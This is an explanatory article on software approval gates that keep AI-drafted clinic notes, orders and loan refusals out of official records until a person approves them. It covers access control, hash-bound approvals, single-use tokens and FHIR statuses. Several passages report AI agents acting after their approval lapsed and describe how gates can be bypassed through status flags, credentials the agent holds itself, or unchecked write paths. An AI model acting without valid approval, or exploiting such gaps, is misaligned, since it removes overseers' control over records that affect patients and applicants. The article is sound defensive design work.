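# Human approval gates between AI output and official records in clinical and financial software

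## What separates an AI draft from an official record

Human approval gates are points in software where an authorised person must accept, change or refuse AI output before it becomes part of an official record. Hospitals use them for AI-drafted clinic notes and orders, and lenders use them for credit decisions and compliance reports. A *draft* is AI output that a program stores or displays but that has no official standing yet. Approved output goes into the *system of record*, the database an organisation treats as the authoritative version of a fact, such as a patient's chart or a bank's general ledger.

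Many of the programs that produce such drafts are decision-support software. The European Data Protection Supervisor's briefing *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) uses the term for systems that give recommendations without making the final decision. US law is narrower for medical software. According to the FDA's guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a program avoids regulation as a medical device only if it meets four criteria. It must not process medical images or signals, it must display or analyse medical information, and it must support or advise a health professional. It must also let that professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that the professional doesn't have to rely primarily on them. This last criterion concerns the software's intended purpose and the information it presents, so a program could meet it even in a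 clinic where no one reads the basis for its recommendations.

### What changes when an entry becomes official

A patient sees a doctor about a painful ankle, and an AI scribe, a program that turns the recorded conversation into a clinic note, drafts a note containing an instruction to start aspirin, which the doctor never proposed. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports this error from a pilot at the University of California, Davis, where a physician rated its potential for harm at 4 on a scale of 0 to 5. Or suppose a lender's model rates a loan applicant as a high credit risk, and the software drafts a refusal that cites a debt the applicant has already repaid. While both texts are still drafts, the only consequence of the mistakes is the time it takes to fix them.

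Once the note is in the chart, other people act on it. *The Myth of Effortless Clinical Documentation Automation* (Preston, Habli and colleagues, 2026) lists referrals, scheduling, letters to patients, handovers and later clinical decisions among the things that depend on clinical notes. It also points out that a scribe could turn a tentative discussion into a definite-looking plan, which a colleague who was not in the room would have to sort out later. For example, a nurse who reads "start aspirin" in the note has no recording to check it against.

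Official entries also have legal effect. US hospital rules in the Code of Federal Regulations (2020) require every chart entry to be dated, timed and authenticated by the person responsible for the service. Regulation B, published by the CFPB (the US consumer finance regulator), requires a lender that refuses credit to send a written notice that gives specific reasons or tells the applicant of the right to ask for them. In its commentary on borderline cases, the CFPB treats a consumer's inquiry as a denied application once the lender has decided against it and told the consumer so, which has not happened while a proposed refusal is still in an officer's queue.

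Anyone with access can also overwrite a draft without leaving a sign of the change. Clinicians, however, normally correct a signed note with a dated addendum, and accountants reverse a wrong posting with a second posting, so both the mistake and the correction stay on file. The same section of the Code of Federal Regulations requires hospitals to prevent unauthorised people from altering patient records.

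### Six steps from model output to record

A draft goes through the same six steps to become a record in both clinical and financial software. The *commit* is the write that turns the draft into an official entry. The *audit log* is a protected, time-ordered record of each action in a system and the person or program that took it.

| Step | Clinic note | Loan refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Generation | The scribe turns the recording into a note | The model scores the application and the software drafts a refusal with reasons |
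| Holding area | The note waits in the scribe's app or among the chart's unsigned notes | The refusal waits in a work queue, marked as proposed |
| Display | The doctor opens the note after the visit | A loan officer sees the proposal beside the applicant's file |
| Decision | The doctor approves the note, deletes the aspirin line or discards the whole draft | The officer approves the refusal, edits the reasons or rejects the proposal |
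| Commit | The signed note enters the chart | The refusal enters the loan file and the notice goes out |
| Log | The system stores who signed which version, and when | The system stores the officer, the model version and the time |

An AI model needs only read access to generate a draft. Stanford HAI's *How To Build a Safe, Secure Medical AI Platform* (2025) describes ChatEHR, a tool that lets hospital staff ask questions about a patient's chart in a chat window. Its models receive chart data through a service with real-time read access, and every call to a model passes through one router that logs it. Changing the chart requires a *write credential*, the key or permission that lets a program alter the system of record, and designers can withhold it from the component that runs the model.

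Holding areas vary more than the table shows. Some scribes run inside the electronic chart, while others, as Preston and colleagues note, are separate apps, and the clinician transfers the text by hand. A pasted note can easily lose its *provenance*, the stored information about where it came from, including which model produced it and who approved it.

At the display step, the loan officer can check the proposal against documents in the file, but the doctor usually has to check the note against memory, because the scribe finishes its summary after the conversation is over. The doctor may have seen several similar patients by then. Omissions are especially hard to spot because nothing on the screen shows them. They were the most common fault in the Davis pilot, where physicians found omissions in 18% of the 356 drafts they assessed and invented content in 11.5%.

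It is hard to tell from a doctor's edits how carefully they reviewed an AI draft. In the 960 notes for which Taylor and colleagues had editing data, doctors changed a median of 9% of the words and left 14.9% of the notes unedited. The physicians found nothing wrong with 68% of the drafts they assessed, so a doctor who read every line would often have had nothing to change. Editing habits also differ a good deal between doctors. In *Ambient AI in primary care*, a survey of British general practitioners, 41% of those using scribes said they correct nearly all the documentation, and 16% said they correct a tenth of it or less.

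### Approval, supervision and later review

"Human oversight" covers more than approval gates. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines it as deliberate activity to reduce the risks of using an AI system, in which people monitor the system and intervene when needed. Its category of real-time oversight includes both a radiologist who corrects the AI-written report on one patient and someone who continuously monitors the system and has the power to halt it. If the person does nothing, a draft that requires approval stays out of the official record, while output that is only monitored can enter it.

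With an approval gate, undecided applications accumulate while the loan officer is absent. Under supervision with power to intervene, refusals go out on schedule unless the officer stops them, so all of them go out if the officer is absent. With review afterwards, entries are already in effect when someone checks them. A compliance team that samples last month's refusals may find the one with the repaid debt, and the lender can reopen the case, but the applicant has been without the loan for a month.

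Organisations often need more than one of these controls. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) asks whether operators can halt an entire system when they suspect a systemic fault, and whether auditors examine a defined sample of decision logs, such as 10%. Sampling can reveal a pattern that isn't visible in a single draft, but only prior approval makes entry into the record depend on a person's decision.

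### Unapproved writes and unreviewed approvals

An approval gate can fail because software writes to the record without approval. *Guarded Commits* (Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from programming. In the past, the person who approved a change to shared code typically also held the login token used to make it, so the same person approved the change and made it. Now an AI agent may hold the token while a person reviews the change in another window, and the change can go through whether or not the person responds. A hospital would be in the same position if its AI scribe's service account could write signed notes.

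A log records that an approval happened, but an entry reading "Alice approved" does not identify which version she approved or under which policy. If the text changed after she clicked, the log can look in order while the chart holds something she never saw. To prevent this, Bindschaedler and colleagues propose a check at the moment of commit that matches the approval to the exact item.

The other failure is approval without review. The right person approves the right version at the right time, and every software check passes, but nobody has examined the content. The EDPS gives the example of Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019. The system compared welfare recipients' reported income with tax data, and discrepancies often led to debt notices. Staff were formally responsible for reviewing the notices, but many processed them without proper review, under performance targets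 that put volume ahead of accuracy.

Targets are one of several causes. *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking it. *Habitual approval* means approving by reflex after many similar requests, and *batch approval* means approving many items at once or in quick succession. Adding a second person does not necessarily help. Under the *maker-checker* rule, common in finance, the person who enters a transaction cannot approve it. This guarantees that two people were involved, but not that the checker read anything.

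Software can require a person's approval without that person reviewing anything, so approval and review need separate evidence. An engineer can determine whether approval was required by trying to write to the record without it. Determining whether anyone reviewed the drafts requires checking which errors reviewers catch.

### Counting what gets through

The *catch rate* is the share of wrong drafts that reviewers correct or reject. A wrong draft that passes review and enters the record is an *escaped error*. As a share of all drafts:

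escaped errors = draft error rate × (1 − catch rate)

Suppose 50 of 1,000 drafts (5%) are wrong and reviewers catch 60% of the wrong ones. They stop 30, and the other 20 (2% of all drafts) enter the record.

Real values for these quantities are hard to find. In the Davis pilot, 19 of the 356 assessed drafts (5.3%) contained an error that a physician rated as a serious risk if left uncorrected. If that sample was typical of all 7,545 notes in the pilot, about 400 drafts had such an error, and a catch rate of 60% would have let roughly 160 into patients' charts. The 60% is hypothetical because the pilot did not measure how many errors remained after signing. The 5.3% is probably too low, since the physicians assessed notes of their own visits and could not report errors they overlooked. One way to measure the catch rate is to place known mistakes, called *seeded errors*, among real items.

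Reviewers catch more errors when they spend longer on each draft. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) uses a formula from search theory in which the chance of finding an error within V minutes is 1 − e^(−V/κ), where κ is the average time it takes to find an error that is there. With κ at 5 minutes, Lijo's illustrative value, a 60% catch rate takes about 4.6 minutes per draft. Halving that time lowers the catch rate to about 37%, so 32 of the 50 wrong drafts get through instead of 20.

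The two terms of the formula also affect each other, because people check less when they expect fewer mistakes. In Lijo's model, a reviewer who knows the true error rate and weighs checking time against the harm of a mistake will check less as the drafts improve. The share of escaped errors then stays flat until the drafts are so good that checking is no longer worth the time. A reviewer who overrates the AI misses more errors. Lijo tested this with an AI model as the reviewer of short financial briefs. When told that the error rate was a tenth of its true value, the AI reviewer let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when given the true rate. Whether people would respond as sharply is unknown, but they seem to be poor at noticing when an AI gets worse. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, only 12.5%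 of 48 participants reported noticing that the AI had become less reliable.

### When reviewers make correct drafts worse

The formula leaves out the 950 drafts that were already right. If reviewers wrongly change 2% of those, they add 19 errors, and the record ends up with 39 wrong entries. Review has then removed a net 11 errors, rather than the 30 calculated from the catch rate alone. A more suspicious reviewer who catches 90% of the wrong drafts but spoils 20% of the good ones would leave 195 wrong entries, nearly four times as many as with no review.

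Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how well people tell a signal from noise, combines both kinds of mistake into one measure called sensitivity. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) applies it to people checking AI-assisted work. Sensitivity is d′ = z(H) − z(F), where H is the share of errors corrected, F is the share of true statements wrongly changed, and z converts a proportion into its position on the normal curve. The reviewer with the 60% catch rate scores about 2.3. The suspicious reviewer catches 50% more errors but scores only about 2.1, so a test that counts only corrected errors rewards reviewers for being suspicious.

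There is good evidence that reviewers overrule correct AI output. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, Yi, Chae and colleagues (2026) had 13 clinicians diagnose 100 ear images alone, then again three months later with an AI's diagnosis in view. The AI's diagnoses were right for 95% of the images. With its help, otology professors improved from 78.7% to 89.7% and junior residents from 54.4% to 86.6%, while senior residents reached 93.8%. Every group would have scored higher by accepting all of the AI's diagnoses. When clinicians rejected the AI's diagnosis, they were right 31.7% of the time. The setting somewhat favored the AI, because the study used only images on which two specialists had agreed and gave the clinicians no patient history. *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, a study of endoscopy for an esophageal condition,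 found that examiners disregarded correct AI guidance in about 16% of decisions.

In lending, human review may harm some groups more than others. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) describes a case in which a model rates an applicant as low risk but flags the rating as uncertain, and the human lender then refuses the loan. If such refusals are more common for members of a protected group, review leaves that group worse off than the model alone would have. Some lenders can spot cases where the model had too little data and make better decisions than it did, but no one has a reliable way to identify those lenders in advance.

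Most gates don't collect enough data to measure the AI's net effect on reviewers' decisions. The review *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* recommends recording the clinician's initial decision, the AI's result and the final decision, then counting changes from correct to incorrect as well as corrections. If a gate shows reviewers the AI's draft first, it doesn't record their initial decision. The hospital or lender then has only the draft and the approved version, and needs someone independent to determine which was right.

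## How software blocks a write that no person has approved

A reviewer can't catch errors in a draft that enters the record without review. Keeping such drafts out is a problem of access control, the branch of computer security concerned with which people and programs may read or change which data. Its main rules predate AI scribes by decades.

### Security rules from 1975 and 1987

Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), proposed eight principles for protecting stored data. The most important one for approval gates is complete mediation, which requires the system to check every access to every object for authority. For a patient's chart, that includes the screen where doctors sign notes, but also overnight laboratory imports, restores from backup and vendors' maintenance scripts, which can all write to the same database. Saltzer and Schroeder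 expressly include recovery and maintenance. They were also wary of programs that save time by remembering the result of an earlier check, because the authority may have changed since. An approval clicked at 10:00 and used to allow a write at 10:30 is one such remembered result.

*A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles* (Smith, 2012) lists complete mediation among the principles that "failed to thrive". By then, least privilege, the rule that each program gets only the permissions its job requires, had become standard practice.

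Under a second principle, fail-safe defaults, the system refuses access unless it finds a reason to allow it. This makes mistakes easier to notice. If an engineer forgets to give a new doctor permission to sign notes, the doctor notices on the first day. If the system instead works from a list of forbidden writes and the engineer forgets an item, unapproved notes go into the chart with no visible sign of a mistake.

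Saltzer and Schroeder also recommend locks that need two keys, like those on a bank's safe-deposit boxes, so that no single accident or deception can open them. In an approval gate, one key is the person's decision and the other is the write credential. They propose a *protected subsystem* for an owner who wants a file to change only if two users agree. Only the subsystem's programs can access the data, and other programs can call them only at fixed entry points.

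David Clark and David Wilson applied similar ideas to business records in *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies* (1987). Military computer security at the time concentrated on secrecy, while businesses, they argued, worried more about fraud and error in their books. In their model, users can change trusted data only by running certified procedures, which limit the changes to permitted ones. The model's terms also fit AI drafting well.

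| Clark and Wilson's term | Meaning | Equivalent for AI drafts |
|---|---|---|
| Constrained data item | Data whose integrity the organisation protects | The signed note or the final loan decision |
| Unconstrained data item | Input that has not yet come under that protection | The AI's draft |
| Transformation procedure | A certified program that takes trusted data from one valid state to another | The approval procedure, which turns a draft into an entry or rejects it |
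| Integrity verification procedure | A check that the trusted data are in a valid state | A check that every AI-drafted entry has a matching approval |

Under Clark and Wilson's rules, a procedure that accepts unconstrained data must either turn every input into valid data or reject it. A program can do this for a typed payment by checking that the account exists and that debits equal credits. But no such check would have stopped the aspirin instruction in the Davis pilot, because it was a well-formed sentence about a real drug. The approval procedure must therefore include a person's judgement. An engineer can certify that the procedure always requests this judgement and acts on it, but can't certify the judgement itself.

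The model also separates duties. The system keeps a list of which users may run which procedures on which data, and whoever certifies a procedure may not run it. In a hospital, the list would allow the AI scribe's account to create drafts but not sign them, and the engineer who maintains the gate would not be allowed to approve notes.

### A guarded commit, step by step

Bindschaedler and colleagues built these rules into a design for AI agents that they call a guarded commit. The steps they describe for shared code also apply to a clinic note. The design stores decisions in an approval ledger (unrelated to a bank's general ledger), which is a list that programs can add to but not alter. It also uses *hashes*, which are short fingerprints that a program computes from a text. Changing even one character produces a different fingerprint.

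1. A program called the transaction manager opens a transaction for the note. It fixes which version of the approval policy applies and which part of the approval ledger counts as existing, so that neither can shift halfway through.
2. A validator examines the plan, a diagram of the steps between the recording and the chart. It confirms that every route to the final write runs through an approval of the right type.
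3. The doctor sees the draft with whatever evidence the policy requires, such as the transcript, and the system stores a copy of that evidence.
4. The doctor approves, edits or rejects the draft. The system adds a record to the approval ledger with the decision, the doctor's identity and credentials, the policy version, the time and the hash of the approved text.
5. The commit adapter, the only program that holds the write credential, compares this record with the write it has been asked to make. It writes the note only if four conditions hold.

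*Path coverage* means that the route the software took included the right kind of approval. Suppose a lender lets any loan officer refuse a small loan but requires a senior underwriter to refuse a mortgage. A loan officer's approval then can't release a mortgage refusal, even if the approval is genuine. The adapter gets the list of completed steps from the software that ran them, never from the AI model, which could report a step that didn't happen.

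The *pinned policy* condition requires the decision and the transaction to have the same policy version and approval ledger state. If the lender tightens its rules at noon, a decision made under the morning's rules can't clear a transaction opened that afternoon.

*Artifact identity* means that the text about to enter the record has the same hash as the text the person approved. When a reviewer edits a draft, the approval record stores separate hashes of the original, the change and the result, and the adapter accepts only the result.

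The remaining condition covers cases where no person makes a new decision. The design lets the system reuse an earlier approval if the policy and relevant context are the same and the earlier reviewer's credentials are still sufficient. It also permits automatic approval under a declared rule if the rule's checks pass. In both cases the system must add a new record to the approval ledger, and a reused approval must trace back to an original decision by a person or a declared rule.

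A write can satisfy all four conditions even if nobody looked at that draft. In replays by Bindschaedler and colleagues, the outcome of a skipped review could differ from what reviewers had actually decided. An organisation that promises human approval of every item, such as every note in a hospital, has to rule out reuse and automation in its policy, because the adapter allows any write that the policy permits.

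In simplified form, the check looks like this:

```
function commit(request):
    tx       = transaction_manager.get(request.tx_id)
    approval = approval_ledger.find(request.tx_id)

    require approval exists and approval.decision in {APPROVE, EDIT}
    require covers(approval, tx.plan, tx.steps_taken)
    require approval.policy_version  == tx.policy_version
    require approval.ledger_position == tx.ledger_position
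    require hash(request.entry) == approval.entry_hash
    require approval.source == PERSON or reuse_or_rule_is_valid(approval)
    require claim_once(approval, request)

    return record.write(request.entry, retry_key = hash(approval))
```

If any `require` line fails, the function stops before the write. The `claim_once` line prevents a second request from using the same approval, but lets the original request retry if its first attempt didn't finish.

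### Why a log entry authorises nothing

An approval authorises a write only if the adapter checks for it first and can't proceed without it. This function never reads the audit log, which programs normally write to after the fact. It would add the note to the chart even if someone had deleted the "Alice approved" entry or Alice had never clicked.

An approval also has to be specific enough for software to compare it with the write. The specification *Beyond Object Validation* (2026) requires an approval to include the type of decision, the approver's role, the exact version of the item, its hash and the time. The type matters because a reviewer may confirm that the figures in a compliance report match the source data without agreeing to send the report to the regulator. Under the specification, software may not use one of these types of approval as the other unless a policy explicitly allows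 it.

Logs are still useful for finding out what went wrong. Saltzer and Schroeder considered whether reliable records of a breach could replace prevention, and compared the idea to an unbreakable padlock on a flimsy filing cabinet, which a thief can break into but not without leaving visible damage. They noted that computer systems rarely used this approach, because a clever intruder can undo the damage and erase the record of it.

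### A draft that changes after approval

If the doctor notices the aspirin instruction in the earlier note, she deletes the line at 10:02 and approves the rest. The approval record holds the hashes of the original draft (starting with 4be1 in this invented example) and her edited version (starting with 91d7).

At 10:04 the scribe's server recovers from a dropped connection and resends its own copy of the note, which still contains the aspirin line. The note's status is "approved", and the log correctly shows the doctor's approval two minutes earlier. A system that relied on the status or the log would file the wrong text under her name.

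The adapter computes the hash of the incoming text and gets 4be1. The approval is for text with the hash 91d7, so the adapter blocks the write and the note goes back to the doctor. The same comparison would have stopped a changed dose, a missing paragraph or a deliberate alteration, so nobody had to foresee this particular fault.

A hash detects changes only to the data that goes into it. If the engineer hashes the text of the note but leaves out the patient's identifier, the approved text can end up in another patient's chart and still pass the hash check. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) examines 17 security advisories about similar mismatches, all since fixed, in three AI agent products. In 12 of them, the approval didn't cover what the agent then did. In the other five, the approval stayed in force although something it depended on had changed, such as a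 rewritten script. Santos-Grueiro proposes tying the approval to the target and the operation as well as the content.

The software must also confirm all of these facts for a single approval, rather than checking each one separately. Suppose a loan officer approves a refusal when the application is at version 7. The applicant then uploads a new payslip, which creates version 8. A second officer approves the refusal of version 8 but soon withdraws the approval. A program that checks each fact separately could find a live approval (the first officer's) and an approval for the current version (the second officer's), and send the refusal even though no live approval covers version 8. Santos-Grueiro uses a similar case with support tickets to argue that one approval must satisfy every check.

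Source documents are a harder problem because they can change while the draft stays the same. Bhatnagar and Marla (2026), in *Arya Forge*, tested a system that releases collections of financial training examples for AI models and ties each approval to a list of file hashes. In 19 constructed cases, the system blocked all 11 that involved faults such as expired approvals, altered files or wrong answers. But it accepted a release after someone had changed the external evidence behind the approval, because it checks that evidence only when it records the approval. For a loan refusal, the equivalent would be a corrected credit report that arrives between the officer's click and the commit. Whether the correction should stop the refusal is a policy decision. If it should, the adapter also has to check the version of the credit report.

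In the same tests, the system was so strict that it rejected four correct examples because their wording differed from its template, including one that gave a ratio in "times". Hash checks have a similar weakness, since an extra space changes the fingerprint. Engineers can put texts into a standard form before hashing them, but they have to make sure this doesn't discard anything that matters.

### Tokens that work once

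Many systems represent an approval as a token, a code that the software issues for one proposed action and releases when the approver clicks. *A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin* (Mylonas, Foti and Varvarigos, 2026) describes a control-room assistant that works this way and lets power grid operators query a simulation of the Greek transmission network. When the AI model proposes an action that needs approval, the system suspends the action and creates a token for that user, session, tool and set of inputs. The token expires after five minutes by default. The operator has to confirm the action on the dashboard and can't do so through a chat message.

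A single-use token might still work twice if two copies of a request arrive at the same moment and both are checked before the token is marked as used. The grid system prevents this with an atomic claim, which checks the token and marks it as used in one indivisible step, so only one request can succeed.

Mylonas and colleagues tested the gate with a program that simulated the operator. With the gate on, no action that required approval ran unapproved, and the system rejected every attempt to reuse a token. With the gate off, all 45 requests that should have needed approval ran without it. The model was the same in both conditions, so the difference came from the software around it.

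Their results also show that an approved action can be incorrect. In 3 of 60 ordinary approval runs, the model proposed an action on one power line when the task had named two. The runs still complied with the approval rule because the gate checks only that the approval matches the proposal. The operator has to notice whether the proposal matches the request.

An approval can also be lost if the system marks its single-use token as used and the write then fails. Santos-Grueiro avoids this by having the database mark the approval as used and store the entry in one operation, so either both happen or neither does. When approvals and records are stored in different systems, the approval service issues a short-lived reservation for the exact write, and the system of record uses up the reservation in the same operation as the write. This requires changes to the system of record, which a hospital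 that buys its chart software usually can't make itself.

### Retries and outages

Network failures complicate single-use approvals. Suppose an adapter posts a $5,000 payment to the general ledger and the posting succeeds, but the confirmation is lost on the way back. The adapter can't distinguish this from a posting that never arrived. Retrying could record the payment twice, but not retrying could leave it out of the ledger.

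Bindschaedler and colleagues prevent duplicate entries with a retry key, which the adapter computes from the hash of the approval record and sends with the write. The general ledger stores the keys it has processed. When the same key arrives again, the ledger returns the earlier result and posts nothing. If the receiving system doesn't support such keys, the adapter would have to search for the entry before retrying, or leave the case to a person.

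If the approval ledger is down, the adapter can't find an approval, so it doesn't write. If the system of record is down, the approval stays in the ledger and the adapter retries with the same key. In the worst case, a write succeeds without a matching entry in the ledger. The design then blocks further writes to the same target or requests a new review, since nobody can be sure what the record contains.

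Under all of these rules, the software leaves an entry missing rather than record it without approval. The delay matters less for a loan refusal, which can wait an hour, than for a note that a hospital ward needs tonight, so hospitals need a way to work during an outage. Clinicians can type and sign notes under their own accounts without weakening the gate, because a person wrote the text. An emergency setting that lets the AI's account write directly would weaken it, and complete mediation applies to that route as to any other.

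### Keeping the write credential away from the model

The safeguards described so far depend on the adapter being the only program that can write to the record, since an AI agent with its own credential could bypass it. Bindschaedler and colleagues note that coding assistants such as Claude Code and Cursor typically run commands in a terminal that can access the user's own credentials. These tools restrict access to files and the network and ask permission before many commands, but an agent that got around the prompts would already have access to those credentials.

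The paper sketches three ways to close this gap:

- The transaction manager issues a short-lived credential that works for one transaction, one step and one text, and gives it only to the adapter.
- The network blocks the AI's machine from reaching the system of record, so that requests have to go through a checking program in between.
- The operating system confines the AI's tools so that they can't see the credential, and offers them a single command for requesting a write.

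An organisation can combine these methods. It also has to check what else holds the write credential, such as an old integration or a vendor's support account, because any one of these can bypass the gate.

*ClinGuard* (Wu, Nagori and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar separation for hospital tasks such as referrals and discharge to a nursing facility. An AI agent proposes an action, and a separate program that follows fixed rules checks the agent's permissions, the evidence, the hospital's policies, the completeness of the proposal and the sign-off it needs. If the action passes, the program signs an authorisation for the hash of that action and the policy versions in force. Connectors with the minimum necessary permissions then carry out the action. High-risk orders remain drafts until an authorised clinician signs them. For other tasks, the system can gain more freedom to act as its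 track record improves, so here too a hospital that promises human approval for everything would have to require it in its own settings. Wu and colleagues built the system on a database of past hospital records and have not used it in live care.

Separating the AI agent from the write path shifts trust to other components. In the guarded-commit design, an attacker who takes over the agent can hold up writes but can't forge an approval, while one who takes over the adapter, the validator, the transaction manager or the approval ledger can defeat the whole scheme. These components are easier to inspect than a language model because they are smaller and more predictable. Saltzer and Schroeder recommended keeping protection mechanisms simple because unwanted access paths don't show up in normal use, so engineers have to find them by reading the code.

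### How far the tests go

Bindschaedler and colleagues tested their validator on 999 synthetic plans with 333 different branching patterns. They planted three kinds of fault: a missing approval step, an approval of the wrong type and an approval that covered only some of the routes. The validator correctly classified every plan as sound or faulty. This is good evidence that the algorithm works as intended on faults its designers anticipated. It handles only plans without loops, so if a workflow lets drafts go back for another round, engineers have to write it out as a finite series of steps.

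They also converted 271,035 records of past human decisions into the approval ledger's format. Of these, 236,532 came from a Wikipedia translation tool, 33,056 from reviews of code written by AI agents and 1,447 from a writing assistant. Recomputing the hash gave the recorded value in all 252,386 cases with a stored text. An auditor could therefore recover the exact text behind these decisions, though any sound storage system should pass this test.

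Neither test involved a live system, clinical or financial material, or an attempt to steal the write credential. The old records contained no proof of the reviewers' credentials, so the researchers assigned invented ones, made a quarter of them invalid, and confirmed that the check blocked those. The tests don't show that the approvals were correct, and the design isn't meant to establish this.

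Santos-Grueiro's experiments come closer to real use because AI agents carried out tasks while their permissions changed. In approval flows built with LangChain, a common toolkit for AI agents, the added check refused 28 writes that LangChain's normal route carried out without valid authority. Speed is not a reason to leave the check out, since it added less than a millisecond on average to operations that took about 50 milliseconds.

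### Weaker designs

The easiest gate to build is a sentence in the AI's instructions, such as "never file a note without approval". Santos-Grueiro tested this approach on five models (versions of GPT, Fable, Sonnet, Qwen and Gemma). The instructions stated the authorisation rule, and in some tasks the approval lapsed or the facts behind it changed before the model acted. When the models received a timely notice of the change, GPT, Fable and Sonnet avoided nearly all unauthorised actions, while Qwen and Gemma avoided fewer. Without a notice, all five usually acted anyway, even when they had a tool that would have revealed the change.

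A related test had GPT, Fable and Sonnet fix software bugs and publish the results. In 12 runs, someone withdrew permission to publish to the live system. When the publishing service checked only that the code was unchanged, all 12 runs still published to the live system. When it also checked the permission, none did. In 11 of 12 runs where the agents received no notice, they published to a test system they had separate permission to use. Agents can continue a task after the software refuses a write if their instructions name a permitted alternative.

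An approval button is stronger than an instruction because a person has to press it, but its strength depends on where the software checks for approval. In a weak version, the screen hides the "File" command until the doctor presses "Approve", but the server accepts a filing request from any program with a valid credential, so a script can file a record without approval. An engineer who tests only the screen will miss this flaw. Even when the button does pause the AI, an approval can stop being valid before the software acts on it. Santos-Grueiro found that LangChain and the developer kit of OpenHands, a coding agent, carry out an approved action without checking for this.

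Many systems store the decision as a status flag beside the draft and file everything marked "approved". Clinical record standards also have their own status fields. A flag can stay in place after the content it describes has changed. Bhatnagar and Marla give the example of a debt calculation that is still labeled PASS after someone has edited the answer. An AI account that can update the draft can often update the flag too, since both may be in the same database row. A script that copies all fields from an approved note to a new one would accidentally mark the new note as approved.

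Saltzer and Schroeder pointed out that a file's access list doesn't fully determine whether a user can reach the file. One also has to check whether the user can change the list, or change who may change it. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) applies this reasoning to AI agents that help scientists run computations. The agents can edit files in the user's project without asking, but they always need approval to write elsewhere in the user's home directory, because those writes could alter the agents' own permission settings. A status flag can be protected in a similar way by letting only the approval service set it and storing a hash of the approved text with it. The AI's account can still change the draft, but any change invalidates the earlier approval because the hash no longer matches.

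## From AI draft to signed entry in clinical records

Clinical software usually uses a status field to distinguish drafts from official entries. Many of these fields follow FHIR (Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources), a standard published by the standards organisation HL7 and the main one for exchanging health data. FHIR divides a patient's chart into *resources*, records that each hold one item, such as a note, a prescription or a blood pressure reading. An AI tool might create other resources besides notes, so a hospital that promises human approval of AI output has to require approval for those too.

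### Preliminary, final and amended

HL7's *CompositionStatus* (2019) defines four statuses for documents in Release 4 of FHIR, which is still in wide use.

| Status | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Preliminary | The content may be incomplete or unverified | The scribe's draft before the doctor has checked it |
| Final | The document is complete and an appropriate person has verified it | The signed note |
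| Amended | Someone changed the document after its release as final, and an authorised person has verified the result | The note after the doctor removes the aspirin line a week later |
| Entered in error | The document should never have existed, and no version of it is valid | A note about another patient |

The status "final" is supposed to mean that someone has checked the document. But the program that sends the text also sends the status, so the status doesn't prove that anyone did. Unless the receiving system blocks it, a program with permission to write notes can send text that nobody has opened and mark it "final".

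The meaning of "preliminary" has also changed. In HL7's newer wording, also used in its ballot version of Release 6, "partial" covers content that may be unverified, while "preliminary" means verified early results are available. A scribe that marks an unread draft as preliminary is correct under Release 4. After an upgrade, the same status would indicate to other programs that someone had verified the content, so engineers have to translate the old status instead of copying it.

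The newer meaning is closer to how radiologists use the word. In many hospitals, a trainee or on-call radiologist reads an overnight scan and issues a preliminary report, and the emergency department acts on it. A senior radiologist issues the final report later, often the next morning. If the two reports disagree, someone has to tell the treating doctor.

A preliminary radiology report has some official standing, and a person has looked at the scan. Neither is true of an AI-written report that is waiting for a radiologist. If the software labels both "preliminary", an emergency doctor could mistake the AI's draft for a colleague's reading. The simplest protection is to keep the draft inside the radiologist's reporting software until the radiologist accepts it.

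### Draft orders and proposed orders

FHIR uses two fields to describe a request. The *status* shows whether the authorisation is in force, and the *intent* shows what kind of request it is. In HL7's *RequestIntent* (2023), a proposal is a suggestion and a plan expresses an intention, but neither authorises anyone to act, whereas an order does.

Clinicians often work with *pended* orders, which a nurse, a trainee or a program has filled in and saved for someone else to sign. For example, a nurse might pend a repeat prescription for the doctor to sign at the end of the morning. The nearest equivalent in FHIR is a request with the intent "order" and the status "draft", whose status changes to "active" when someone signs it.

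An AI tool could suggest a blood test as either a draft order or a proposal. If it is a draft order, the doctor's signature changes the status of the existing resource. If it is a proposal, the software has to create a second resource, because the intent of a request can't change. HL7's draft guide *Clinical Order Workflows* requires the new order to refer back to the proposal.

In an approval gate, proposals have two advantages over draft orders. The chart keeps both the AI's suggestion and the doctor's order, so an auditor can compare them. With a draft order, the doctor's edits replace the AI's version unless the system stores old versions. A server can also restrict the AI's account to creating proposals. An account that can edit draft orders may be able to activate them too, which is the weakness of status flags described earlier.

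An active order needs a further trigger before work starts. HL7 lists three that make an order actionable: a tag on the order, a task that points to it, or a message that implies someone should carry it out. An engineer checking the gate therefore has to find out which accounts can create those tags, tasks and messages, as well as which can activate orders.

FHIR also has a category, the *reflex order*, for orders that nobody approves individually. Software generates a reflex order from an earlier order and its first results. For example, a laboratory may run a second thyroid test because the first was abnormal, and the doctor's approval of the first test covers the second. A hospital that wants a person to approve each AI-suggested test has to stop the AI tool from filing its suggestions as reflex orders.

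### An AI scribe note from recording to signature

*For the record* (O´Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues, 2026), a review of AI scribes in dentistry and wider healthcare, describes how a scribe produces a draft. Speech recognition turns the recording into a transcript that identifies the speakers, and a language model then writes the note, sometimes with information from the existing chart. In one comparison the review cites, scribes drafted a note for a 15-minute visit in about a minute. In simulations, clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit a draft.

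The company that makes the record system largely determines where the draft waits for review. *A Conceptual Model for Ambient AI Adoption* (Biro, Pines and colleagues, 2026) explains that vendors such as Epic and Oracle Health restrict what an outside scribe can display and how clinicians can interact with it. The same scribe may therefore have different review screens at different hospitals.

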